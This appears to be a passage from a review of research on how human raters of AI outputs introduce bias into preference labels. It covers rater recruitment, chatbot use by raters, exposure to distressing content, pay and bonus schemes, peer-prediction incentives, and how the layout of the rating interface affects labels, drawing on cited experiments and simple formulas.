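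Recruitment does produce such differences. Eckman and colleagues cite research in which crowdworkers were younger, better educated and poorer than the general population, and spent more time at home and alone, as well as a study by Pei and Jurgens in which raters' personal characteristics predicted how offensive they found a text. The choice of platform also matters. In a Pew Research Center test that the course reproduces, the average error on 20 benchmarks ranged from 5.8 to 8.1 percentage points across seven online samples. Participants answered survey questions about themselves, so the test is evidence that providers recruit different people, but it doesn't measure how far their ratings of AI outputs would differ.

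Researchers could separate the two effects by assigning raters to workplaces at random. They could also send the same people the same items through two platforms, in random order and with enough time in between for the raters to forget their first answers. This should be feasible on open platforms, where one person may have several accounts (the worker in Colombia uses five).

Differences in existing data, such as the one between NVIDIA's two contractors, are much harder to interpret because the people, languages and prompts all differ. A comparison between raters in Grace's office and Americans who rate from home would be even harder to interpret, because the country, pay, employer and hours would differ as well as the workplace.

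Recruiting people for their expertise does not guarantee expert labels, which is a further problem for comparisons of crowds with experts. A scientist with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that, apart from one task, people with and without doctorates did the same work. A former Outlier worker with a background in business said a reviewer who did not know the subject had marked down their work.

A change in Google's rules raises the same concern. According to Android Authority, GlobalLogic's raters used to have instructions to skip any prompt that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics, but new instructions told them not to. AWU-CWA and TechEquity date the change to late 2024 and say that raters now judge the parts of these prompts that they understand.

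Someone who can't follow a proof can still tell whether it is clearly written and well laid out. If many raters judge specialist answers this way, their labels will depend more on presentation, and the raters may still agree with one another quite well. This is an inference about the rule's likely effect.

Confirming it would take labels from before and after the change, alongside experts' labels for the same prompts.

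### Raters who pass the work to an AI model

Raters can also hand their tasks to a chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts of research papers. They estimated from keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. The figure is three years old and comes from a writing task on one platform. Raters who choose between two responses may have less reason to cheat, because choosing takes less effort than writing a summary. But cheating would also be harder to detect, because there is no text to analyse unless raters have to justify their choices in writing, as NVIDIA's raters did.

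More recent work looks at AI agents, programs that can complete a whole task without a person at the keyboard. Eckman and colleagues cite *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which compares several suppliers of online participants. Gordon works for Prolific, which sells access to such participants and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The study is more relevant to open platforms than to an office like Sama's, where staff check in by biometric scan.

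Raters who secretly use a chatbot could improve some labels. Eckman and colleagues cite cases in which language models did better than crowdworkers, but they also list biases that models share with people, including a preference for the first option. If 40% of raters used the same chatbot, and it chose the first response in 60% of cases where people would split evenly, the first response would win 54% of those cases. Showing the responses in random order would stop this bias from favouring either of the models being compared, but it would not remove a bias toward, say, longer answers.

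Agreement would rise at the same time. Suppose any two raters normally agree on 70% of items, the chatbot agrees with a person just as often, and it always gives the same answer to the same item. If 40% of raters used its answers, both raters in a random pair would be using them 16% of the time. Average agreement would then rise to about 75%, which a manager might mistake for better work.

### Does sustained distress shift preferences?

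Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that strained raters come to prefer comforting responses, which acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions, mirror the user's emotions and put off practical advice. If they are right, a strained rater comparing responses to a message about a bereavement would choose one that focuses on the grief over one that soon suggests a counsellor.

The proposed mechanism draws on two lines of psychological research. People use their own feelings as information when they judge something, so a rater who feels comforted by a response may take that as a sign of quality. Distress also makes people seek closeness and safety, which could make comforting language more attractive. Strain could affect preference data if raters carry it over from other work, such as labelling violent content for the same contractor, or if they encounter distressing material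 in the comparisons themselves. In either case, the ratings of colleagues who share a queue and schedule could shift together.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

1. The longer raters' total exposure to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditionally validating responses.
2. Models trained on the affected labels show the comforting pattern most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
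3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts and resemble each other on neutral ones.
4. On prompts about distress, affected models offer more validation relative to advice and referrals.
5. On prompts at the border between emotional support and safety refusal, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to engage supportively instead of giving a standard refusal.

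Only the first prediction is about raters' labels, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The others are about the finished models, which also reflect their other training data, their system prompts and what their developers wanted. The second prediction is especially weak as evidence, because even a well-rested rater would want more sympathy in an answer about a death than in one about train times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk contrast this prediction with training that makes a model equally warm on every subject.

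Their proposed audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five responses per prompt from each model. One of its measures is the ratio $(V+1)/(R+1)$, where $V$ counts sentences that validate the user's feelings and $R$ counts sentences that redirect the user toward coping strategies or resources. A response with four validating sentences and one redirecting sentence scores 2.5, and one with two of each scores 1.

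Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to try the measures on three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for part of Tulu 3's training, so the trial could show a comforting style passing from one model to another. They acknowledge that it can't show that distress caused the style.

An audit of the labels would be more informative, but it would need rater identities, timestamps, and records of what each person had seen and which tasks they had done. Researchers could then check whether a rater's choices change as the share of distressing prompts in their recent work rises. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say it would count against the hypothesis if labels stayed stable after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the guidelines, or if they did not drift within sessions.

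Evidence from content moderation suggests that this kind of work causes strain. Dawn reports that moderators for Meta in Spain, Kenya and Ghana have brought legal action over alleged psychological harm. The union survey is more relevant to AI raters because some of its respondents evaluated AI outputs. In that survey, 70% said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 62% had no mental health support from their employer. Only 1% had a time limit on such work. A worker at the contractor Telus described the toll of watching videos of people dying and of cats being tortured.

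Other evidence suggests exposure is uneven, which would make the overall shift smaller. Most respondents to the union survey said they could opt out of sensitive content or move to another project, although some feared losing work if they did. Scale AI told AFP that it warns workers about sensitive topics in advance and lets them stop a task at any time.

Neither the lawsuits nor the survey measured whether distress changes people's judgments or makes them prefer comfort. Another Telus worker said that sensitive material left them drained and lethargic, and sometimes made them stop working. Such exhaustion could just as easily lead to careless labels, or to missing labels when the rater stops.

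Who ends up doing this work also complicates the first prediction. One of Google's contract raters, a former victims' advocate, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they always sign up for sensitive tasks because of that background. Someone like this may have firm views about how to comfort people before they start rating. If such people take on most of the distressing material, and raters who find it upsetting leave, long exposure will be correlated with particular preferences even if exposure changes nobody. Comparing raters' labels with their own earlier ones would address part of this problem. Randomly assigning raters to distressing or neutral material would address more of it, but would expose people to possible harm for the sake of the experiment, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that such studies would need ethical review.

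## Does pay change the labels or only the amount of work done?

Pay is easier to study than distress, because researchers can vary it at random without harming anyone. The experiments below mostly used Amazon Mechanical Turk, and none involved rating AI outputs. Participants looked for typos, compared pictures or marked dips in the brightness of stars, tasks for which the researchers knew the right answers.

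An employer can change how much raters earn, what they are paid for, and when they lose pay. The table lists the effects we would expect from the incentives alone.

| Feature of pay | Effort | Who accepts the work | Direction of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | More, if care seems to make payment likelier | More people, including more who live on the income | None in itself |
| Pay per item | Less time per item | Fast workers | Toward the label that takes least thought |
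| Pay per hour | More time per item | Slower workers | None in itself |
| Pay per flag or mark | More searching | People who flag readily | Toward flagging |
| Bonus for accuracy | More, if care improves the answer | People who expect to earn it | Toward the employer's idea of a correct label |
| Bonus for agreement | More effort, or just more guessing | People who expect to side with the majority | Toward the answer others seem likely to give |
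| Threat of non-payment | Enough to feel safe | People who can afford the risk | Toward labels a reviewer would accept |

### The level of pay and the fear of losing it

The best-known finding is that higher pay increases the amount of work people do but not its quality. Mason and Watts (2009) offered Mechanical Turk workers different fixed amounts per task and let them do as many tasks as they liked. Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) note in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* that workers who earned more per task completed more tasks, but the quality was no higher. Mason and Watts suggested that the higher rate gave these workers no extra motivation because they also thought their work was worth more.

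Later studies have had mixed results. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues, 2021) describes one study that paid people 2, 10 or 50 cents for a five-minute task and another that paid between $2 and $8. Neither found that pay affected quality. A third, which paid $4, $8 or $10 an hour, found that higher pay generally gave better results. Nesta's *What improves the performance of crowdworkers analysing tweets for disaster relief* reports an experiment in which higher pay sometimes made the labels less accurate.

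Accounts of another widely cited paper, by Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig (2015), conflict. Saravanos and colleagues quote them as saying that pay rates have "virtually no detectable influence on data quality". A review, *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*, reports more narrowly that pay did not generally affect internal consistency, or how well a person's answers to related questions fit together. But readers whose posts were collected by Altmetric, which tracks online mentions of research, describe the paper as showing that pay does affect quality. Internal consistency, like correlation, would not reveal a shift that moved every score equally.

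Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that higher pay can improve work, and offered a reason why other experiments had missed this. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article containing 20 planted typos. Everyone had accepted the job for 50 cents. Some then learned they would get another dollar whatever they did, and these workers found 1.3 more typos on average than those who got only 50 cents.

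Ho and colleagues attribute this to fear of rejection. An employer on Mechanical Turk can reject work, which leaves the worker unpaid and lowers their approval rating. To test the effect of this, the researchers promised some workers that they would be paid if they found at least one typo, and made sure that one appeared in the first few lines. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it. Workers normally seem to try to meet a standard that nobody has told them, and to try harder when they have more to lose.

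Ho and colleagues express this as a formula for what a worker expects to gain from work of quality $q$:

$$U(q) = p\,\Pr(\text{base} \mid q) + b\,\Pr(\text{bonus} \mid q) - c(q)$$

Here $p$ is the base pay, $b$ is the bonus, $c(q)$ is the effort needed to reach quality $q$, and the probabilities are the worker's own guesses. If payment is certain, raising $p$ adds the same amount at every level of quality, so it gives workers no reason to work harder. The data only partly fit this prediction. The guarantee also reduced the number of typos found by 1.3 among workers who got the unconditional dollar, but the reported differences imply that this dollar raised the number found by about 1.5 even when payment was guaranteed. Either some workers did not believe the guarantee, or higher pay also motivates people in another way.

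*Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, a longer-running experiment on Mechanical Turk, found that pay affected how satisfied workers were and how many dropped out, but not how well they performed. It too attributes the lack of effect on performance to the risk of rejection.

A rater looking for typos can most safely avoid rejection by finding more of them. But a rater who is choosing between two condolence letters and worries about rejection may pick the one that is easier to defend to a reviewer, such as the longer or more formal one. If many raters had the same idea of what reviewers want, they would share this bias. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

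Pay can also change the labels by changing who gives them. In *How to Minimize Dropout Rate on Mechanical Turk*, Litman examined 30 studies on the platform and found that low-paid workers were more likely to abandon a task and spent less time on each question. If an employer advertised the same task at two rates, most people would choose the better-paid version, so comparing the two versions would raise the same problem as comparing different workplaces.

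Ho and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment. They paid workers 5 cents to sign up for notices about future tasks, then picked 800 and randomly assigned 200 to each of four pay schemes. Each worker could see only their own version of the job. Workers had to say whether the two pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical. Those on a flat $1.50 got more pairs right than those on a flat 50 cents, and the number who completed the task did not differ significantly between the schemes. Workers who accepted the job for 50 cents and then learned of an extra dollar did about as well as those who knew about the $1.50 from the start, so gratitude for a surprise does not explain the improvement.

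Even generous pay does not guarantee attention. Saravanos and colleagues paid 564 highly rated workers more than $22 an hour to complete a survey, and 126 of them (22%) failed at least one attention check. Most of the failures came from a check that people passed only if they strongly agreed that they had been attentive enough, and some honest people would merely agree. Only 31 people failed the questions with obvious answers, such as whether they had ever consumed water. The study had no lower-paid group, so it can't show whether the money helped.

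### Bonuses for accuracy

In the proofreading experiment, Ho and colleagues offered another group a $1 bonus for finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. This group also found 1.3 more typos than workers with no bonus. The improvement was about the same as when everyone got the extra dollar, but the average cost was 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50. A five-cent bonus made little difference. Workers also didn't clearly improve when the bonus required finding 100% of the typos that others found, perhaps because some gave up.

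Bonuses had little or no effect on two other tasks. People who copied out handwriting already got about 95% of the words right. People who transcribed recordings of speakers with heavy accents got only about 75% right, but those who spent longer did no better, so they may have reached the limit of their ability. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses improve quality only on tasks where extra effort improves it, and recommend a small trial to check whether people who spend more time do better work. Extra effort probably improves some ratings of AI outputs more than others. A rater who spends another ten minutes checking an answer's citations will find more errors, but someone choosing between two poems may gain nothing from the extra time.

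*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) compared the effects of a bonus and better instructions. The 307 raters, recruited through the platform Prolific, each labelled the same 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not for a wheelchair user. A third of the raters received clear rules, including one that ramps must have a handrail. Another third received rules that left out some of these details. The rest received a vague standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help. About half of the raters could earn an extra £3 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct.

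Raters with the bonus got 80.1% of the labels right, compared with 78.2% for those without it. The instructions mattered more. Accuracy was 85.6% under clear rules, 76.8% under incomplete rules and 74.9% under the vague standard. Raters with the bonus spent 27% longer on each image, so they were trying harder, but their accuracy rose significantly only if they also had the clear rules.

This comparison favours the clear rules, because one of the researchers had used them to decide which labels were correct. A rater given the vague standard might reasonably judge a gentle ramp without a handrail to be barrier-free, and would be marked wrong under a rule they had never seen. Some of the 11-point gap therefore reflects which raters knew the rules used to mark their labels. Laux and colleagues acknowledge this objection, but reply that raters who had the rules still made errors and that the rules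 follow German building codes.

The comparison between bonus and no bonus doesn't have this problem, because both groups included people given each of the three sets of instructions. But raters can't work toward a bonus if they can't tell what counts as correct, which may be why the bonus made no clear difference under the vague standard. It's also unclear how large the bonus was relative to base pay. The paper gives the base pay as £4.50 for the task, but the text participants saw gave it as £4.50 an hour, or about 35 pence for a task that took under five minutes.

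### What average accuracy can hide

Even a perfect measurement of how pay affects accuracy would not settle whether pay biases labels. Suppose raters check 100 AI responses, 50 of which are harmful. On hourly pay, they flag 40 of the harmful responses and 10 of the harmless ones, so 80 of their labels are correct. Their employer then starts paying them per flag, and they flag 46 of the harmful responses and 16 of the harmless ones. They still label 80 responses correctly, but they now flag 62% of responses instead of 50%.

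In general, let $\pi$ be the share of harmful responses, $h$ the share of these that raters flag, and $f$ the share of harmless responses that they flag by mistake. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi h + (1-\pi)(1-f)$$

$$\text{share flagged} = \pi h + (1-\pi)f$$

When half the responses are harmful, raising $h$ and $f$ by the same amount leaves accuracy unchanged but raises the flagged share by that amount. If pay had this effect, an experiment that reported only accuracy would miss it, even if raters flagged many more responses.

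In the picture-comparison task of Ho and colleagues, half of the pairs were identical, so workers who became readier to answer "different" would get more of the differing pairs right but more of the identical pairs wrong. In the proofreading task, the main result counted only real typos, so it would not show whether workers on a bonus also "corrected" more words that were already right.

Laux and colleagues report accuracy separately for entrances with and without barriers. Raters with the vague standard correctly labeled only 60% of the entrances with barriers, while those with clear rules correctly labeled 76%. Accuracy on barrier-free entrances was much higher, between 86% and 95% depending on the group. Together with the overall accuracies, these figures imply that raters called about 65% of all entrances barrier-free under the vague standard and about 60% under the clear rules, when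 the correct share was 50%. Under both sets of instructions, then, raters missed barriers more often than they reported barriers that weren't there. A system trained on these labels could learn to overlook barriers.

### Paying by the mark, the item or the minute

Mao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence here that a pay scheme can push labels in one direction. They adapted a task from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers look for planets around distant stars. When a planet passes in front of its star, it blocks some of the light and causes a dip in a graph of the star's brightness. Workers on Mechanical Turk drew a box around every dip they thought a planet had caused. Of the 1,000 graphs in the pool, the researchers knew the right answers for 250, because those contained simulated dips.

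The researchers randomly assigned 356 workers to be paid per mark, per graph or per minute, whether or not their marks were correct. They set the rates so that hourly earnings would be similar. In the table, precision is the share of marks that fell on a true dip, and recall is the share of true dips that workers marked.

| Pay scheme | Average hourly earnings | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Precision | Recall |
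|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.97 cents per mark | $4.80 | 28 | 1.90 | 0.635 | 0.485 |
| 3.31 cents per graph | $5.58 | 21 | 1.38 | 0.660 | 0.454 |
| 8 cents per minute | $4.80 | 35 | 1.35 | 0.713 | 0.497 |

Workers paid per mark made 41% more marks than those paid per minute but found no more of the true dips, so most of their extra marks must have been wrong. They did find significantly more of the faintest dips than workers paid per graph. This is what we would expect if they had lowered their threshold for marking something.

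The workers do not seem to have cheated on a large scale. They were allowed up to eight marks per graph and averaged fewer than two. Mao and colleagues had suggested beforehand that someone paid per mark might "see" more dips without meaning to be dishonest. Many workers said they stopped because they were worried about the quality of their work.

The payment scheme appears to have mattered more than the amount. In a pilot with different workers, those paid per mark received more than twice the rate in the main experiment and earned about $11 an hour. They made 1.96 marks per graph, close to the main experiment's 1.90. The comparison is imperfect because workers in the pilot had discussed the job and its pay on online forums.

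Raters of AI outputs sometimes work under similar incentives, as on the Outlier project that paid only when a model failed. The size of the effect may differ there, because a faint dip in a noisy graph may be easier to imagine than a wrong answer to a sum. Ordinary comparisons of two responses pay the same whichever one the rater picks, so pay could affect the labels only through speed. In the graph task, workers paid per graph spent about 40% less time on each one than workers paid per minute, and found fewer of the true dips.

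Researchers could use the same design for preference labels. After all the raters had accepted the job, researchers could randomly assign them to be paid per comparison or per hour, then count how often each group chose the longer response or the one shown first.

### How does a careless rater choose?

If pay per comparison makes raters hurry, the effect on the labels depends on what people do when they are not reading carefully. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that they choose at random. In their model, a rater treats a share $\eta$ of comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If $p$ is the probability that a careful rater prefers the first response, the probability that the label favours it is

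$$\Pr(\text{first}) = \eta p + (1-\eta)\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Choosing at random out of carelessness weakens the measured preference but doesn't reverse it. If 60% of careful raters prefer the shorter response and everyone chooses at random on 30% of comparisons, the shorter response still wins 57% of the time. With enough labels, a developer would learn which response people prefer.

Now suppose that careless raters pick the longer response instead, because they can see its length without reading it. If the first response is the longer one, then

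$$\Pr(\text{first}) = \eta p + (1-\eta)$$

With the same figures, raters now choose the longer response 58% of the time, although most prefer the shorter one when they are careful. The longer response gets a majority once raters are careless on more than a sixth of comparisons, and collecting more labels would not correct this.

An experiment on medical images suggests that careless errors can fall mostly in one direction. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers to mark the 90 cells in each image. Pay rates were the same for everyone, but the researchers told one group that they would discard its labels. That group found about 7% fewer cells than a group that knew nothing about the purpose of the work. Missing a cell takes less effort than marking one, so careless workers tend to mark too few. The message also affected who did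 the work. In the group that expected its labels to be discarded, 72% of people labelled at least one image, compared with 81% of those who believed they were helping cancer researchers.

The difference between the two kinds of carelessness also matters for pay. Liu and colleagues propose to show raters some comparisons twice, without relying on an expert to say which label is right, and to base pay on how often they repeat their choice. A careful rater may still change their mind, with probability $\delta/2$, and a coin-flipper gives the same label twice half the time. The expected consistency is then

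$$\Pr(\text{same label}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta(1-\delta)$$

This rises with care, so a bonus for consistency rewards careful work. But someone who always picks the longer response gives the same label every time. If raters give each comparison the same amount of care on both showings, and pick the longer response whenever they are careless, the formula becomes

$$\Pr(\text{same label}) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta\delta$$

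The share of choices that a rater repeats falls as care increases. If $\delta$ is 0.1, a perfectly careful rater repeats 95% of their choices and one who only looks at length repeats 100%, so the bonus would go to the less careful rater.

Liu and colleagues also compare a fixed bonus for consistency above some threshold with pay that rises steadily with the rate of repeated choices. As the number of repeated comparisons grows, both schemes approach the result an employer could get by observing quality directly, but steadily rising pay does so faster. If the number of comparisons quadruples, the remaining shortfall drops to about a quarter with steadily rising pay and to a little under half with the fixed bonus. These results depend on the coin-flip assumption, and neither scheme would discourage raters from choosing by length.

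### Paying raters to agree

An employer who doesn't know the right answer can reward raters for matching each other. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, compared social and financial incentives on Mechanical Turk and found that workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting others' answers. Ho and colleagues add that the bonuses were only about three cents, and that among four schemes tying pay to performance, only a penalty for disagreeing with others clearly affected performance.

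Paying raters a bonus for matching other raters' labels can work when the true answer is also the one that others are most likely to give. But when people's judgments differ, it rewards raters for hiding theirs. Suppose a rater prefers the shorter of two responses but thinks that 70% of colleagues will choose the longer one. An honest label then has a 30% chance of earning the bonus, compared with 70% for a dishonest one. If everyone reasons this way, agreement rises and the minority's view disappears from the data. This can happen even if raters are wrong about what their colleagues prefer. If they all expect each other to choose the longer response, they will all choose it to earn the bonus, so their labels agree.

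Peer-prediction schemes try to make honesty pay by comparing raters' labels more carefully. One of two early examples cited by Liu and colleagues, by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), uses each rater's label to predict a colleague's label and pays according to how accurate the prediction is. For example, suppose raters flag 10% of responses overall, but when one rater honestly sees harm in a response, there is a 40% chance that a colleague will flag it. With a simple bonus for matching, the rater expects to earn more by not flagging, since the colleague probably won't flag it. Under peer prediction, a flag produces a forecast of 40%, and no flag produces one of about 7%. The most accurate forecast has the highest expected payment, so the rater expects to earn more by flagging. To set these payments, the employer has to know in advance how raters' judgments are related, and honesty pays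 only if colleagues are honest too.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) removed the need for that advance knowledge. Their scheme rewards two raters based on how often their labels match on the same item, minus how often they match on unrelated items. Raters who accept everything match 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. If honest raters each accept half of all outputs and match on 80% of shared ones, they match on 50% of unrelated ones by chance, so their reward is proportional to the 30-point difference.

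The subtraction removes the reward for ignoring the items altogether, but not for relying on the same superficial feature as other raters. Suppose two raters always choose the longer response, which appears first in half of the comparisons. They agree on every shared comparison, and their labels match on half of the unrelated ones, so they earn a reward for 50 points, more than the honest raters earn. Dasgupta and Ghosh's argument for honesty assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true answer, and a shared preference for length violates that assumption.

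## Does the rating interface push labels in a consistent direction?

Raters on the same project usually see the same screen, so if the screen affects their judgment, it will probably affect many of them in the same way. Some of these effects depend on where a response appears, and a developer can even them out by placing responses at random. Random placement doesn't even out others, such as the effect of a suggested answer, because they follow the response wherever it appears.

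### Five versions of one labelling task

The best evidence that layout alone can change labels comes from the five-design experiment mentioned in the first section. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one design. Raters labelled tweets for hate speech, which expresses hatred toward a group or is meant to humiliate or insult its members. They also labelled them for offensive language, which is highly offensive but doesn't meet that definition. A tweet could contain both. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets, and each of the 3,000 tweets received three labels under each design.

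| Version | Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

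The tweets, definitions and examples were the same throughout, so the differences must come from the layout or from chance. Chance matters more than one would expect with 9,000 labels per version, because only about 180 people labeled each version. If raters' personal rates of flagging vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, two random groups of 180 will typically differ by about 1.6 points. The gap between A and E is much larger, at more than seven points. The gap in hate speech between B and C is smaller, at 1.4 points, although Kern and colleagues report it as statistically significant.

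Version A produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. They offer two explanations for the low counts but can't determine which is right. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on when both applied, perhaps favouring hate speech because it came first in the list. Seeing the two categories together may also have made them think too hard about the distinction. Kern and colleagues say they should have included a sixth version with the options reversed, which would have isolated the effect of the order.

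In versions D and E, raters applied each label less often when it came second than when it came first. Fatigue could explain this, but so could seeing the same tweets a second time, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

The effect went in a different direction in an earlier experiment. Kern and colleagues report that in 2022, Beck and colleagues found more offensive language with one screen (40.0%) than with two (33.8% or 35.4%, depending on the order). Layout changed the labels both times, but we can't predict from these results which way a new layout would push them.

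Kern and colleagues then trained a separate model on the labels from each version. They used BERT, a language model much smaller than today's chatbots, and tested each model on 750 tweets held back from training. The model trained on version A was the worst at detecting offensive language, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on the combined labels from all versions, compared with 0.79–0.80 for the others. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it. The version A model's predictions also agreed less with those of the other four models (alpha of 0.68–0.75) than those four models' predictions agreed with each other (0.86–0.90). For hate speech, the model trained on version C did worst, with a balanced accuracy of 0.68.

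Models scored no higher on test labels from their own version than on test labels from the others. The results therefore showed no sign of the inflated test scores that Reidsma and Carletta found in their simulation when training and test labels shared an error.

Kern and colleagues chose many tweets that earlier raters had disagreed about, and layout might have less effect on how people label clearer material. Their raters were also classifying tweets rather than judging AI outputs. But forms for rating AI outputs often combine several questions too, such as a preference and a list of problems. Showing those questions together or separately could change how many problems raters report.

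### Left and right

A rater who is unsure, or not reading closely, may pick the response on the left because they read it first. Suppose raters do this on a share $s$ of comparisons and judge the rest properly, and a share $p$ of proper judgments favour response X. If X appears on the left half the time, its expected win rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[s + (1-s)p\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-s)p = (1-s)p + \tfrac{s}{2}$$

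This is the same formula as for the coin-flipping raters in the previous section. If $p$ is 60% and $s$ is 20%, X wins 58% of the time with random placement. If X is always on the right, it wins only 48% of the time and looks like the worse response.

If the software randomises the order of each pair only once and shows all three raters the same order, their labels for that pair still share a bias. The bias cancels over many pairs, but the three raters will agree more than they should. Randomising the order separately for each rater avoids this.

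Raters can favor the first response in a pair because it is better, rather than because of its position. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students in computer science judge 720 pairs of AI responses from a public dataset released by Anthropic. The students preferred the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%, and had no preference 20% of the time. They had also scored every response on its own from 1 to 5, and 23% of the first responses got the top score, compared with 16% of the second ones. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the first responses were better, which probably explains most of the difference in preference. The experiment did not swap the positions, so it can't rule out a small position effect.

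Researchers can shuffle the options in a list in the same way. In version A of the tweet experiment, shuffling would have removed hate speech's advantage as the first option, but raters could still have ticked only one box when two applied.

### Scores and comparisons

A rater's severity affects scores but mostly cancels out in comparisons. However, seeing two responses together makes the differences between them more noticeable. For example, a rater might not mind a slightly dull answer until they see it next to a livelier one.

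Scoring responses individually and comparing them in pairs often gave different results in an experiment by Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), *Peering Through Preferences*. The experiment used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. One group of 13 Mechanical Turk workers scored the responses individually from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 compared them and could call a tie. The researchers combined three workers' labels for each item, then checked whether the higher-scoring response also won the comparison.

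| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% |
| Tie in one format, preference in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues describe this as disagreement on about 60% of pairs, but most of it involves ties, and ordinary disagreement between people could also account for much of it. Within the comparison format, they measured how often one rater matched the majority of three others, counting a tie against a preference as half a match, and got 62.7%. By the same count, the two formats match on about 63% of pairs. A majority of three is steadier than a single rater, so if the format made no difference, two majorities should match somewhat more often than a single rater matches a majority. The format may therefore have had some effect, but a much smaller one than you would expect from the 60% figure.

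It is also unclear which way the format pushed the labels. According to the paper's abstract, raters gave denser responses higher scores but favoured accuracy when comparing. In the example that Bansal and colleagues discuss, however, the raters who compared responses chose the denser one, and those who scored them marked it down. Length made no difference to the comparisons, since the preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words.

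Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment is a better test because the same students used both formats on the same responses, at different times and in a new order. A student's scores and comparisons gave opposite winners in only 12% of cases. Two different students using the same format contradicted each other more often, in 14% of cases with scores and 19% with comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev argue that the formats may measure different aspects of quality. But no student repeated the task in the same format, so some of the 12% presumably comes from students changing their minds. In the three-day test described in the first section, people reversed 32% of their own choices without any change of format, although that test used a different task and different options.

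They also found no evidence for the common belief that comparisons are more reliable than scores. Kappa for the preferred response was 0.40 when students compared responses directly and 0.38 when the researchers inferred the preference from scores.

Professional translators agreed more when they marked errors in two machine translations side by side than when they marked errors in one at a time. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three people judge each translation in both of these ways, and also by simply picking the better of two. For English to German, agreement (alpha) was 0.23 with one translation at a time, 0.36 with two side by side, and 0.24 when translators only picked the better one. For Chinese to English, the differences were smaller (0.22, 0.25 and 0.24).

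The translators also marked errors much more consistently when they saw two translations side by side. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, they marked the same words in both 68% of the time, compared with 27% when they saw each translation alone. The ranking of the translation systems stayed stable across all three formats, so the side-by-side layout seems to have removed inconsistencies that had affected both systems about equally.

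In Bansal and colleagues' work, by contrast, the rating format may have changed which model won. They trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and had each reward model pick the best of 64 responses to each prompt. People then judged the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared responses directly, the reward model trained on comparisons won 45.1% of the time and the one trained on scores 39.2%. When people scored responses separately, the one trained on scores led by 0.7 percentage points. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the reversal could be due to chance. Even so, developers who report a win rate should say which format produced it.

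AI raters may be more sensitive to the rating format than people are. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that irrelevant features reversed about 35% of AI raters' comparisons but only 9% of preferences based on their scores.

### Scales, defaults and ties

The range of a scale limits which differences raters can record. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, about 80% of responses scored above 4 out of 7, and many got a 7. If two responses both deserve a 7 but one is better, their scores tie. This may be one reason 41% of pairs tied on scores but only 31% tied in direct comparisons. As models improve and more responses reach the top of the scale, the average scores of good models will move closer together even if their quality does not. Shuffling the responses doesn't remove this effect, because every rater uses the same scale.

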